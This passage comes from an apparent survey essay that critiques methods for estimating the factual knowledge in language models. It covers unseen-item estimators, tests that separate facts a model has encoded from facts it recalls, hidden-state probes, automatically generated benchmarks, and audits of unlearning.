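| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 298 | 306 | 97% |

GPT-3.5 listed more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues consider this plausible because GPT-4o had more training data. Adding the estimated unseen items reverses the order of five of the 36 model pairs for theorems and five for diseases.

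Li and colleagues report that, across their experiments, models typically express only 20 to 50% of their estimated knowledge. For theorems, only Qwen2.5 7B falls in that range. They also counted two variants, one covering a wider range of mathematical results, such as lemmas and laws, and the other covering only diseases of particular parts of the body. Across all four counts, 14 of the 36 shares lie between 20 and 50%. The range fits some of their other experiments better, such as one on finding medical documents, but in another, on answering biomedical questions, all nine shares were between 10 and 15%.

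The variants also allow a check on the estimates. Every unseen disease of a body part is also an unseen disease, so the estimate for diseases of body parts cannot exceed the estimate for all diseases. Yet the estimates for Mistral 7B imply 1,234 unseen diseases of body parts and only 417 unseen diseases of all kinds. For Qwen2.5 7B, they imply 95 and none. Similarly, the estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash imply more unseen theorems than unseen mathematical results, a category that includes theorems. Four of the 18 pairs of estimates are therefore impossible, and the error for Mistral is at least several hundred diseases. By comparison, GPT-4o's lead over GPT-3.5 in theorems is 125.

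Any unseen theorems are also ones that almost never appear in the models' answers. Even if each of GPT-4o's 702 theorems had appeared only once in 600,000 answers, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next answer is a new theorem would be about 0.12%, or one in 850.

### Predicting a hundred times as many answers

Li and colleagues tested the method by using a half, a third or a quarter of the answers to predict how many new theorems the rest contained. The predictions closely matched the real numbers, but these tests only went up to *t* = 3. For theorems, *t* = 100 means 60 million further answers.

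They could have tested a much longer extrapolation without new prompts by using 300 of the 30,000 replies to predict the other 29,700. The starting sample would have been smaller, but the test would have shown whether the method works at all when extrapolating that far.

Li and colleagues chose *t* = 100 because the estimates stopped rising much at around *t* = 80. However, the formula produces this plateau whatever the model knows. As *t* grows with *k* fixed, the weight on items seen once approaches *k* and the weight on items seen twice approaches −*k*(*k* − 1)/2, so the estimate has to level off. For *k*, they used 6, 8 or 10, whichever did best in their tests on hidden answers.

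The plateau can be misleading. Suppose that 100 items have appeared once, 50 twice, 33 three times and so on, with 100/*s* items appearing *s* times. In this pattern, a special case of Fisher's model, the expected number of new items is 100 × ln(1 + *t*), which keeps growing as *t* increases.

| *t* | Expected new items | Estimate with *k* = 6 | Estimate with *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
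| 3 | 139 | 133 | 137 |
| 10 | 240 | 196 | 218 |
| 100 | 462 | 239 | 283 |
| 1,000 | 691 | 244 | 292 |

A researcher who tested the formula up to *t* = 3 would find it accurate, but at *t* = 100 it would miss 40 to 50% of the new items. With *k* = 6 and *t* = 100, chance also adds a standard error of about 177 in this example, nearly three quarters of the estimate. The real errors could be smaller, because the theorem counts may follow another pattern and a model's stock of theorem names is presumably finite, but the tests on hidden answers cannot show whether they are.

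There is also a mathematical limit to how far ahead anyone can predict. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, proved that smoothed estimators work up to a *t* proportional to the logarithm of the sample size, and that no method can do better for every possible distribution. The limit exists because, as Efron and Thisted explained, a sample contains almost no trace of very rare items. The natural logarithm of 600,000 is 13.3, and a *t* of 100 is more than seven times that, though 13.3 is not an exact cut-off because the limit also depends on how much error is acceptable.

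Their error bound for the version in KnowSum makes the difference clearer. It concerns the squared error as a share of the largest possible value, which would occur if every further answer were new and the estimate were zero. Leaving aside a constant factor, the bound is

*n*<sup>−log₂(1 + 1/*t*)</sup>.

For 600,000 answers, the bound is 0.004 at *t* = 3 and 0.83 at *t* = 100. Always guessing half the maximum, without looking at any data, would never exceed 0.25, so the bound is not useful at *t* = 100.

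The limit applies to the worst case, and extra assumptions can extend the range. For example, *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021) assumes that the frequencies of rare items follow a power law. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, proposes a simple formula for this case. If *S* distinct items have appeared, *n*<sub>1</sub> of them once, the number of new ones is about

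*S* × ((1 + *t*)<sup>*n*₁/*S*</sup> − 1).

For Shakespeare, this gives about 11,700 new words at *t* = 1, close to the other estimates. At *t* = 100, it gives 227,000, more than six times Efron and Thisted's lower bound. The word counts alone are not enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth, and Li and colleagues' theorem counts have the same limitation when extrapolated that far.

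### Answers that come in lists

Li and colleagues treat 30,000 lists of 20 theorems as 600,000 observations. The lists are independent, because each came from a separate query with the same prompt. This is an advantage over a sample of Shakespeare's plays, since his later plays may differ from his early ones. But the theorems within a list are not independent. A model that has just named one theorem about prime numbers may well name another, and it will usually avoid repeating a theorem it has already listed.

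This need not bias the estimate. Efron and Thisted point out that most of their calculations, including the basic formula, do not require different words to occur independently. Their standard error assumes this independence, so the usual error bars may be much too narrow for lists.

Eriksson studied this version of the problem, in which each observation is a set of items, such as a pack of trading cards or the butterflies caught on one day. If each set has up to *B* items, the worst-case squared error grows with *B*². In the worst case, the 20 theorems in a list always appear together, so 30,000 lists are no more informative than 30,000 single answers. The natural logarithm of 30,000 is 10.3, and that of 3,000, the number of disease lists, is 8.0, which makes *t* = 100 look still more ambitious.

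Eriksson also gives a rule of thumb, for predictions up to *t* = 1, that dependence hardly matters if the pairs of items that first appear together are few compared with the items discovered. A first list of 50 valid diseases alone contains 1,225 such pairs, and GPT-4o named only 589 diseases in the whole experiment, so dependence may matter a good deal here.

Error bars can fail even when items are sampled individually. Eriksson drew about 1,000 words at random from *Hamlet* and predicted how many new words five times as many draws would add. With a smoothed estimator slightly different from KnowSum's, the 95% intervals contained the true number only 14.7% of the time. Eriksson's own estimator achieved 95.5%, so better tools exist for moderate extrapolation. Calculating satisfactory error bars for lists with strong dependence is still an open problem.

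### What the totals measure

The estimated total for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 201 theorems, compared with 1,331 for Llama 3 3B, a far smaller model. Claude very likely knew more than that. The method estimates how many theorems a model would eventually list in response to one prompt, which depends on how much its answers vary. If a model always listed the same 20 theorems, none would have appeared only once, and its estimated total would be 20 even if it could state thousands of others when asked about them.

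Li and colleagues' tests support this reading. The number of theorems seen and the estimated total both rose with clearer instructions, longer lists, a higher temperature, and switching off a common sampling rule that excludes the least likely words. None of these changes affects the facts stored in a model's weights. The share seen therefore measures something different from recall in BeQu, which compares a model's answers with an outside list of facts.

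The totals are also sensitive to mistakes in grouping. With *k* = 6 and *t* = 100, each item seen once adds about 5.8 unseen items to the estimate. If a variant of a theorem's name is seen once and counted as a separate theorem, the total rises by nearly seven, including the variant. For theorems found through MathSciNet, Li and colleagues used the search term as the identifier after standardizing its format and spelling, so two different names for one theorem could count as two theorems.

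Naming a theorem is also much easier than understanding it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their check confirms that a theorem exists, but a model that lists the Hahn–Banach theorem may be unable to state it. KnowSum also discards invalid answers at the second step, so it does not estimate how many false beliefs a model has yet to express.

### Comparing models at equal coverage

Researchers who only want to compare models can avoid long extrapolations. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measured how varied the claims of 27 models were on 155 topics. They gave each model 200 prompts adapted from real users' requests for help with writing, split the responses into single claims, and grouped claims that entailed each other. They then estimated the coverage of each sample as

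1 − (*f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*) × (*n* − 1)*f*<sub>1</sub> / ((*n* − 1)*f*<sub>1</sub> + 2*f*<sub>2</sub>),

where *n* is the number of claims, and *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of groups with one claim and two claims. The last factor is usually close to 1, so this is nearly the Good-Turing estimate of coverage.

If models A and B in the earlier example had given 500 answers each, their coverage would be about 92% and 98%. Comparing the number of distinct items in those answers would favour B, because its sample is closer to complete. Wright and colleagues avoid this by randomly discarding claims until every model's sample has the same coverage as the least complete one. This method does not require predicting uncollected answers, but it cannot estimate the total number of items a model knows.

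They found that newer models made more varied claims than older ones in three of the four model families, but nearly all models made less varied claims than the first 20 pages of a web search. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, but in BeQu they tended to score higher on precision and recall combined. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they suggest that the variety of a model's claims is a poor guide to how much it knows. This may help explain why Llama 3 3B did so well in the theorem experiment.

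### More recent work

All nine models in Li and colleagues' tables are now old, and nobody seems to have rerun the experiments on newer ones. Researchers have used the same statistics for purposes other than measuring how much a model knows. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to one prompt could have, to help measure the model's uncertainty. Under a simple assumption about how often each meaning occurs, ten answers should miss at least one whenever there are more than four meanings. *UCS* (2026) uses a smoothed estimator to help choose worked examples for prompts.

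*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's total capacity for facts differently, using a fixed set of questions about obscure facts that a model cannot work out from language alone. It relates the scores of 93 open models to their published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and uses this relationship to estimate a closed model's effective size from its score. In tests that left out one open model at a time, the estimate was within a factor of two of the true size for 72% of models and within a factor of three for 86%.

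This method does not depend on how varied a model's answers are, so a model is not penalized for repeating itself. But it estimates the number of parameters, not the number of facts, and it assumes that closed models store facts about as efficiently as open ones of the same size. It also does not measure knowledge that the questions don't cover.

### The choice of category

Because KnowSum has no list of questions, Li and colleagues did not have to think of particular theorems, but they still had to think of theorems as a category and of a database in which to look them up. Availability bias therefore remains in the choice of categories, and the counts of theorems and diseases do not indicate how many hobbies, art styles or village festivals a model could name.

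A broader prompt, such as a request for any 20 facts, would remove the category but would probably produce the same famous facts repeatedly. Repeated crawls are a more promising source of data because their contents vary between runs, and a researcher can count how many runs each triple appeared in. The items within a run depend on one another, so each run would count as a single, very large sample, and ten runs would support only a short extrapolation, perhaps to the next ten.

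## Knowledge a model holds but does not state when asked

Unexpressed knowledge is knowledge a model has but does not state when asked. A better list of questions can reveal unqueried knowledge, which the model was never asked for, but not unexpressed knowledge. If a model wrongly answers a question about the musician Bobby Paterson, adding other questions to the list will not help, but rewording that question or giving the model more time to reason might elicit the right answer.

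A wrong answer does not show whether the model lacks the fact or failed to produce it. An empty answer is even harder to interpret because the model may have learned to withhold information, as GPT-5.4 possibly does about people. Researchers therefore need a second test of whether the model holds the fact that doesn't require it to answer an ordinary question.

### Encoded but not recalled

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark for studying knowledge that a model holds but does not state when asked. It has 2,150 facts from the introductions of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions for each. One fact is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

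To find out whether a model has encoded this fact, Calderon and colleagues give it the article's text up to the words "along with bassist" and have it continue. Models trained for conversation may continue differently, so a second test gives the same text and then asks for the bassist's name. The text does not contain the answer. The model learned to predict the next words of such passages in training, so a correct continuation suggests that the fact is stored in its weights.

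To test recall, they remove the passage and ask four questions. Two are differently worded direct questions, such as who the bassist was, and two are reverse questions, such as which band Paterson formed with the others. (The remaining four of the ten are multiple-choice versions.) Each model answers every question eight times, and a question's grade is

*g* = *c* / (*c* + *i*),

where *c* and *i* are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. A model passes a question if *g* is above 0.5. It has encoded the fact if it passes at least one of the two passage tests, and it knows the fact if it passes all four recall questions.

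They ran the recall questions with and without "thinking", which is text that a model writes before its answer. They always tested encoding without it, because a model that reasons might work the fact out from others. The results place each fact in one of five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
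| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

Thirteen models produced more than four million graded answers. Frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25 to 33% when they answered without thinking (the paper gives 26 to 34% elsewhere). With thinking, they still failed to recall 11 to 12%.

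Among Google's smaller Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall failures rose over the same range, peaking at 33% even with thinking.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a five-point gap. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones, a 21-point gap. Thinking added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. On this evidence, a strong model may have learned obscure facts, like those in Head-to-Tail, even if it scores poorly on them.

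Reverse questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Thinking reduced this gap from nine points to two. Earlier researchers called the problem the "reversal curse" and often attributed it to models storing a fact in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues disagree, because the gap disappeared in the multiple-choice versions. On those, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

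But a model could pass the multiple-choice version with a fact stored in only one direction. If "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can start from the band and check whether Paterson was its bassist, which follows the direction of the original text. Thinking could help in the same way, by letting the model list bands and check each one. The results show that the model holds the fact, but they are weaker evidence that it stores a link from Paterson to the band.

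### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rules

A model needs one pass out of two to have encoded a fact and four out of four to know it. This difference alone can produce a gap. Suppose that the passage does not help at all, and that a model has the same chance of passing each of the six tests, independently of the others. If that chance is 95% for popular facts and 80% for rare ones, the results would be as follows:

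| | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded (at least one of two) | 99.75% | 96% |
| Known (all four) | 81% | 41% |

The encoding rates differ by less than four points and the recall rates by 40. This resembles the pattern for Gemini 3 Pro, although nothing in the example separates storage from recall. Real results on the same fact are far from independent, so the rules probably explain less of the real gap than they do in the example. A cleaner comparison would use only the direct question, with and without the passage, because the two tests are otherwise the same.

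Including reverse questions also considerably lowers the share of facts counted as known. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed on 38.2% of all the facts, and in 46% of these cases it failed only on reverse questions. With direct questions alone, about 79% of the facts would have counted as known instead of 62%.

The model might also guess the answer from clues in the passage. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, and the smallest Gemma model, given the same passages, passed for at most 15% of the facts. The clues are therefore rarely enough to reveal the answer, though a stronger model may infer more from them. *LUMOS* (2026) criticises both behavioural tests and studies of models' internals for rarely checking what a model was trained on, which would help distinguish knowledge from guessing.

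One result suggests that the encoding test detects stored knowledge. Among facts that models failed to recall without thinking, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded ones in models trained to reason, but at most 20% of the others. Some of the encoded facts may have been easier, but thinking seems to help mainly with facts the model has encoded.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

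As a network processes text, each layer computes lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict whether an answer is correct, and compared its predictions with what they could learn from the model's output.

They used Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, small open models from 2024, and about 1,700 questions from Wikidata. The questions ask whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another model mark them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. They then paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculated

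*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

The three external scores tested were the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model marks the answer as correct when shown it. The internal score is the probe's estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. A model counts as having "hidden knowledge" if the internal score gives a significantly higher *K* than the best external score.

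One example is a question to Gemma 2 about which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Two answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma generated "BMW" with a probability of 76% and "Volvo" with about 1%. Ranking the answers by this probability put the correct one first in three pairs. The best external score did so in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

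However, the probe gave "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being correct. That was enough because *K* depends on how the probe ranks the answers, not on whether it would classify them as correct.

The probe gave the highest *K* for all three models on all four kinds of question. Its *K* was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. These are relative increases, such as 0.50 to 0.70 for 40%, so they do not mean that 40% of the models' knowledge is hidden.

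### Does the probe find knowledge or learn it?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may succeed because of what it learned in its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure as

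selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If both accuracies are high, the first probe's success is weak evidence about the model. A linear probe can easily memorise labels here, because a hidden state in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, enough to fit almost any labelling of the 4,000 answers that Gekhman and colleagues used for training.

They guarded against this by testing the probe on facts that were not in its training data. They removed training questions that also appeared in the test, and for marriages they made sure that no couple in the training questions reappeared in the test with the spouses swapped. The probe therefore cannot have learned from its training data that Volvo makes the B58.

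The probe could still have learned what right answers tend to look like. The filters allow the same company to be the right answer in both training and test questions, so the probe might learn that Volvo is often correct. The right answers in its training set also matched Wikidata's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature, which produces odder text. A probe that favoured cleanly written names would have an advantage whenever Gekhman and colleagues added a reference answer from Wikidata. Adding other people's spouses or other companies from Wikidata as wrong answers would show whether this affects the results.

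In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small Qwen model answered "yes" to every question about whether a conclusion followed from some premises, so it was right exactly half the time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.962, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a probe that had only the conclusion scored 0.817.

More than two thirds of the improvement over chance therefore required no premises. When the wrong conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, the second probe fell to 0.592 while the first still reached 0.915, so there was also information about validity. The premises were in the prompt, so the result does not measure stored facts. A similar check for *Inside-Out* would test how well the probe ranks the answers without seeing the question.

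*Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that much of probes' reported accuracy comes from superficial patterns in the questions. These patterns cannot explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because *K* compares answers to the same question. *Masked by Consensus* also compares probes on a model's own hidden states with external probes. If an external probe ranked the answers about the B58 equally well, the ranking would not be evidence of anything specific to Gemma.

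The comparison between the probe and the external scores was also uneven, since only the probe was trained on 4,000 labelled answers. The model might state some of the hidden knowledge if given a better prompt or a little training. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a fact that seems accessible only from inside a model may be one the model can recall in the right context.

Even a good probe may not separate truth from falsehood when a model firmly holds a false belief. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether what it recalls is true. In these states, errors from a strong but misleading association look much like correct recall. Probes are therefore a doubtful way to find false beliefs that a benchmark has missed.

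### One right answer in a thousand

For 56% of the questions in *Inside-Out*, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer, which the model had never generated, above every wrong answer. The share was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also assigned the reference answer a probability below 1%.

The opposite case is a right answer that appears only once, which may be luck. For a capital city, someone who picked blindly from a list of 200 would be right at least once in 1,000 attempts with a probability of more than 99%. Gekhman and colleagues avoided such questions by choosing relations with many possible answers. Even so, the share of questions that the models "know" depends heavily on the rule:

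| Rule for counting a question as known | Average of three models |
|---|---|
| The model's default answer is right | 21.2% |
| The probe picks a right answer from the 1,000 samples | 23.7% |
| The probe picks a right answer after the reference answer is added | 32.0% |
| At least one of the 1,000 samples is right | 44.3% |

The last rule's result is more than double the first's, but only someone who already knows the answer could pick it out. A user who asks about the B58 once will most likely get the answer "BMW". Nobody could use an address that appears once in 1,000 answers without a way to tell it from the wrong ones, though it might worry a privacy auditor. A single appearance of the right answer is better evidence of knowledge if comparable wrong answers appear less often.

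A model may hold a fact even if the fact never appears in many sampled answers. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 100 answers per question from three models, with thinking on and off. The share of questions with at least one right answer was higher with thinking on, and in some cases nearly double. Most of the questions were simple and required no chain of reasoning.

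Part of the benefit of thinking came from extra computation. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.6% on SimpleQA Verified without thinking and 26.2% when its thinking was replaced with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Recalling related facts also helped. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini gave a wrong name without thinking but the right one after listing the earlier kings.

A drawback of the method is that the related facts can be false. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the thinking were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Harder questions explain some of this difference, but it remained when answers to the same question were compared.

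By default, models also don't recall as well as they could. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models did not do their best reasoning on recall questions unless told to think step by step, and that further training could improve that reasoning. Samples from one prompt, however many, therefore measure only what that prompt can elicit, and so do the estimates of unseen items.

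### The same fact in different formats

A fact may not be simply present in or absent from a model. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed two OLMo models through training and tested 230 facts, such as capitals and official languages, in six formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice and true-or-false.

If all formats drew on one store of facts, a model that could name the capital of France in one format should also be able to name it in any other format it had learned to handle. This prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases for the smaller model and in 50.3% for the larger one. Facts that first appeared in formats where the model produces the answer usually carried over to other formats better than facts from formats where it only chooses or judges one.

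The failure rate depends on the threshold for counting a model as able to handle a format, which Elhelo and colleagues set at 25% of the facts. A model that had just passed this threshold may still have failed because it lacked skill with the format rather than a separate copy of the fact. Some facts also appeared in the second format later than predicted, so 47.9% is not the share that the finished model lacked.

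Elhelo and colleagues found more direct evidence inside four other models. For each fact and format, they searched for a small set of components that the model needed for that combination. In one set of tests, on countries' official languages, switching these components off reduced accuracy on the chosen combination by 29 to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, changed by no more than 8%. They designed the search to favor sets with this property, but it could have found none, and they checked the results with wordings they had not used in the search.

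Reasoning before answering seems to help partly because it lets a model retrieve a fact through components that it normally uses for other formats. In a test on landmarks, switching off the components for one format reduced accuracy by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly but by only 12 to 30% when it reasoned first. These tests covered only well-known facts that the models could already state in every format, so the results may differ for obscure facts.

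### What a benchmark then misses

How much knowledge a benchmark misses among the facts it asks about depends on what counts as knowledge. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 62% of WikiProfile's facts. If knowing a fact means answering those questions, the behavioural sense used so far, the benchmark misses none of the known facts it asks about. If encoding a fact is enough, it misses about a third of the facts it asks about. If recognising an answer is enough, a multiple-choice test may detect some of these missed facts, but it will also count facts as known that the model cannot produce unaided.

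None of these answers is evidence about facts outside the benchmark. WikiProfile uses only the introductions of Wikipedia articles, and its filters reduced 5,000 candidate facts to about 2,200 before a final manual check. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that these facts are relatively prominent, and even the rarest come from subjects with a Wikipedia page. The encoding rate of 95 to 98% therefore cannot be assumed to hold for the many entities that appear in the crawls but in neither Wikipedia nor Wikidata. *Inside-Out* covers only four relations, and the study of training by Elhelo and colleagues covers five.

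Adding more facts would widen these sampling frames, but both kinds of test require the answer in advance. A researcher can remove Bobby Paterson's name from a passage only if someone has written the passage, and a probe can rank "Volvo Buses" first only if that answer is among the candidates. To test whether a model has encoded the hobbies of little-known people, a researcher would first need a reliable list of those people and their hobbies.

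## Generating questions automatically to find what a benchmark left out

A language model can write thousands of questions from documents that contain the answers, so nobody has to think of each fact in advance. The replies are as easy to grade as those in an ordinary benchmark. Researchers have used this approach to look for weaknesses that standard tests miss, and to check whether a model still holds facts that its developers tried to remove.

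### Searching for a revealing topic

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) treats benchmark design as an optimisation problem. Its program looks for a topic that is salient, which for factual questions means that its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. The topic should also be difficult, measured by the best model's error rate, and have high separability, meaning that the models' scores are far apart. Finally, it should be novel, meaning that tests on it should rank models in an order that older benchmarks would not predict.

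To calculate novelty, Li and colleagues need a table of the same models' scores on older benchmarks. Let *v* be the accuracies of their 17 models on the new topic. A linear regression finds the weighted sum of the old scores that comes closest to *v*, which gives a predicted accuracy for each model. Then

novelty = 1 − rank correlation between the predicted accuracies and *v*.

If the old scores predict the order perfectly, novelty is zero. If they predict it perfectly except that one model falls from 6th place to 16th and the next ten models each move up one place, novelty is about 0.13 by Spearman's formula for rank correlation. The measure is conservative in one respect, because the regression uses the new accuracies to choose its weights, which makes the old benchmarks look more predictive than they are.

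The search runs for eight rounds. In each, GPT-4 Turbo proposes five topics, reads Wikipedia articles about the salient ones and writes 50 questions with answers for each topic. Another model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers the questions without seeing the articles. The program adds that model's accuracy on each topic to GPT-4 Turbo's next prompt, so that it can propose harder topics later. At the end, all 17 models answer the questions, and the program picks the topic with the highest sum of novelty, difficulty and ten times separability. GPT-4 Turbo then writes 300 to 500 questions on that topic. Each search costs about $15.

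GPT-4 Turbo needed the articles to write difficult questions. When it wrote economics questions without them, the best models answered every one correctly. The economics set it wrote using the articles had a novelty of 0.43 and a difficulty of 32%, compared with 0.13 and 6% for four economics and business subjects in MMLU.

One topic the search found was Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. Gemini Pro, one of Google's early Gemini models, had an average rank of 6 on the MMLU subjects but came 16th of 17 on Fordism. OpenChat-3.5, a small open model, rose from an average rank of 8 to 2nd place. Li and colleagues describe Gemini Pro's result as a knowledge gap, though refusing to answer would also lower a model's rank.

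Fordism is a well-known subject, so the older benchmarks had missed a weakness in a popular area, not only in the long tail. The Fordism result is an exception to the strong correlations usually found between benchmarks, but the program chose the topic for that reason, so the result does not show how common such reversals are. When Li and colleagues made GPT-4 Turbo choose topics more randomly, the search settled on trade disputes over rare-earth elements instead.

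### Following errors through Wikipedia

AutoBencher depends on a model to propose topics. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, instead use the tested model's mistakes to choose what to test next. They assume that a model that fails on one paragraph will probably fail on similar ones. They applied this method, called stochastic error ascent (SEA), to 28.8 million paragraphs from English Wikipedia.

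SEA starts with 40 paragraphs from 13 broad categories. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rewords them to reduce mistakes caused by wording alone, for a total of 25 questions per paragraph. If the tested model gets more than half of them wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error". SEA then looks for articles whose summaries resemble the source errors, finds the most similar paragraphs within those articles, and draws 40 of them for the next step. It drops a source error if the model's average error rate on the paragraphs found from that source error is below one half.

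The search ends when the budget runs out. In the main runs, the budget was 20,000 questions, enough for 20 steps and 800 paragraphs, or about 0.003% of the collection. Writing the questions cost about $30 per model. Answering them cost from 35 cents for GPT-4o-mini to $48 for DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of reasoning.

Song and colleagues compared SEA with AutoBencher by testing eight models on about 2,000 questions from each method. The average error rate was 38% with SEA and 30% with AutoBencher, a difference of eight percentage points, which they report as a relative increase of 26.7%. For DeepSeek-V3, the rates were 42% and 26%.

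The set-up favoured SEA. AutoBencher produced a single collection of questions for all eight models, with one benchmark for each of the 13 categories, while SEA adapted its questions to each model and could drop categories where that model made few mistakes. AutoBencher is also designed to do more than find errors. Song and colleagues' test of their own method is more convincing. When they replaced the similar paragraphs with random ones, the cumulative error rate barely rose as the search went on, which shows that following earlier mistakes helps to find new ones.

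A search of this kind can get stuck on one weak spot. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, address this by dividing the budget between new topics and variations on known failures. Their program builds a tree in which each question can lead to further questions. To decide which branch to extend, it gives each question the score

failure rate + *β*√(ln *N* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of times the program has already extended that question, *N* is the number for the question above it in the tree, and *β* controls how much the program explores. Suppose that *β* is 1 and *N* is 11. A question extended ten times, with eight failures, scores 0.80 + 0.49 = 1.29. One extended once, without a failure, scores 0 + 1.55 = 1.55, so the program tries that branch next.

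Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures on existing benchmarks formed two clusters, while those found by ProbeLLM formed 11. When Huang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of failures from both sources, few clusters contained both. This suggests that ProbeLLM found new kinds of failure, but a model wrote the new questions, so its style may also have set them apart. The questions include programming and mathematics, so not all the clusters reflect gaps in factual knowledge.

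### Did the model really forget?

In unlearning, developers try to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous information from a model without retraining it from scratch. An audit of unlearning is an unusually direct test of availability bias, because the auditor knows which texts the model should have forgotten and can compare a short list of questions about them with a much fuller one.

The standard benchmark MUSE has 100 questions about a collection of news articles and 100 about a collection of books. It uses a Llama 2 model trained on both. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning via Knowledge Graph Traversal*, built a much larger set from the same texts in three stages:

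1. A program extracts triples from the texts, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School). Together, the triples form a knowledge graph, a network of entities linked by relations.
2. It deletes triples that also appear in texts the model should remember.
3. DeepSeek-V3 receives each remaining triple with the passage it came from, and writes up to five questions about it.

For the books, 41,123 triples shrank to 27,254 after the second stage and produced 111,855 questions. For the news articles, 16,912 triples produced 69,609 questions.

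The second stage matters because a correct answer about a shared fact doesn't show that unlearning failed. Without this stage, the news set would have had 126,224 questions. For one unlearning method, the published counts imply that the model gave matching answers to about 24% of the questions about shared facts and 7% of the others.

Jiang and colleagues counted an answer as remembered if it contained all the words of the reference answer. In a separate count, another model judged whether the two had the same meaning. After one type of unlearning on the books, word matching found no remembered answers with MUSE and 1,435 with the larger set.

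That contrast is weaker than it looks, because 1,435 is only 1.3% of the larger set. If a model remembered 1.3% of the facts, 100 random questions would miss all of them about 27% of the time. Percentages make the comparison fairer:

| Unlearning method (books) | MUSE, same words | Larger set, same words | MUSE, same meaning | Larger set, same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 4.2% | 15% | 34.3% |
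| Gradient ascent | 6% | 3.1% | 7% | 28.9% |
| Preference method, with a penalty for drift | 4% | 3.1% | 8% | 28.9% |
| Preference method, with extra training | 0% | 1.3% | 34% | 16.2% |
| Task vectors | 25% | 4.2% | 15% | 34.2% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely. The preference methods treat that text as examples of bad answers. One version penalises changes in the model's output on texts it should keep, and the other continues to train on those texts. The task-vector method trains the model on the unwanted text, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

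The gradient ascent results are better evidence that MUSE misses retained knowledge. On MUSE, the share of answers with the same words fell by 76%, from 25% to 6%, so the method seemed to have removed most of what the model knew about the books. On the larger set, the share fell by only 26%. The gap is too large to be due to chance in MUSE's 100 questions.

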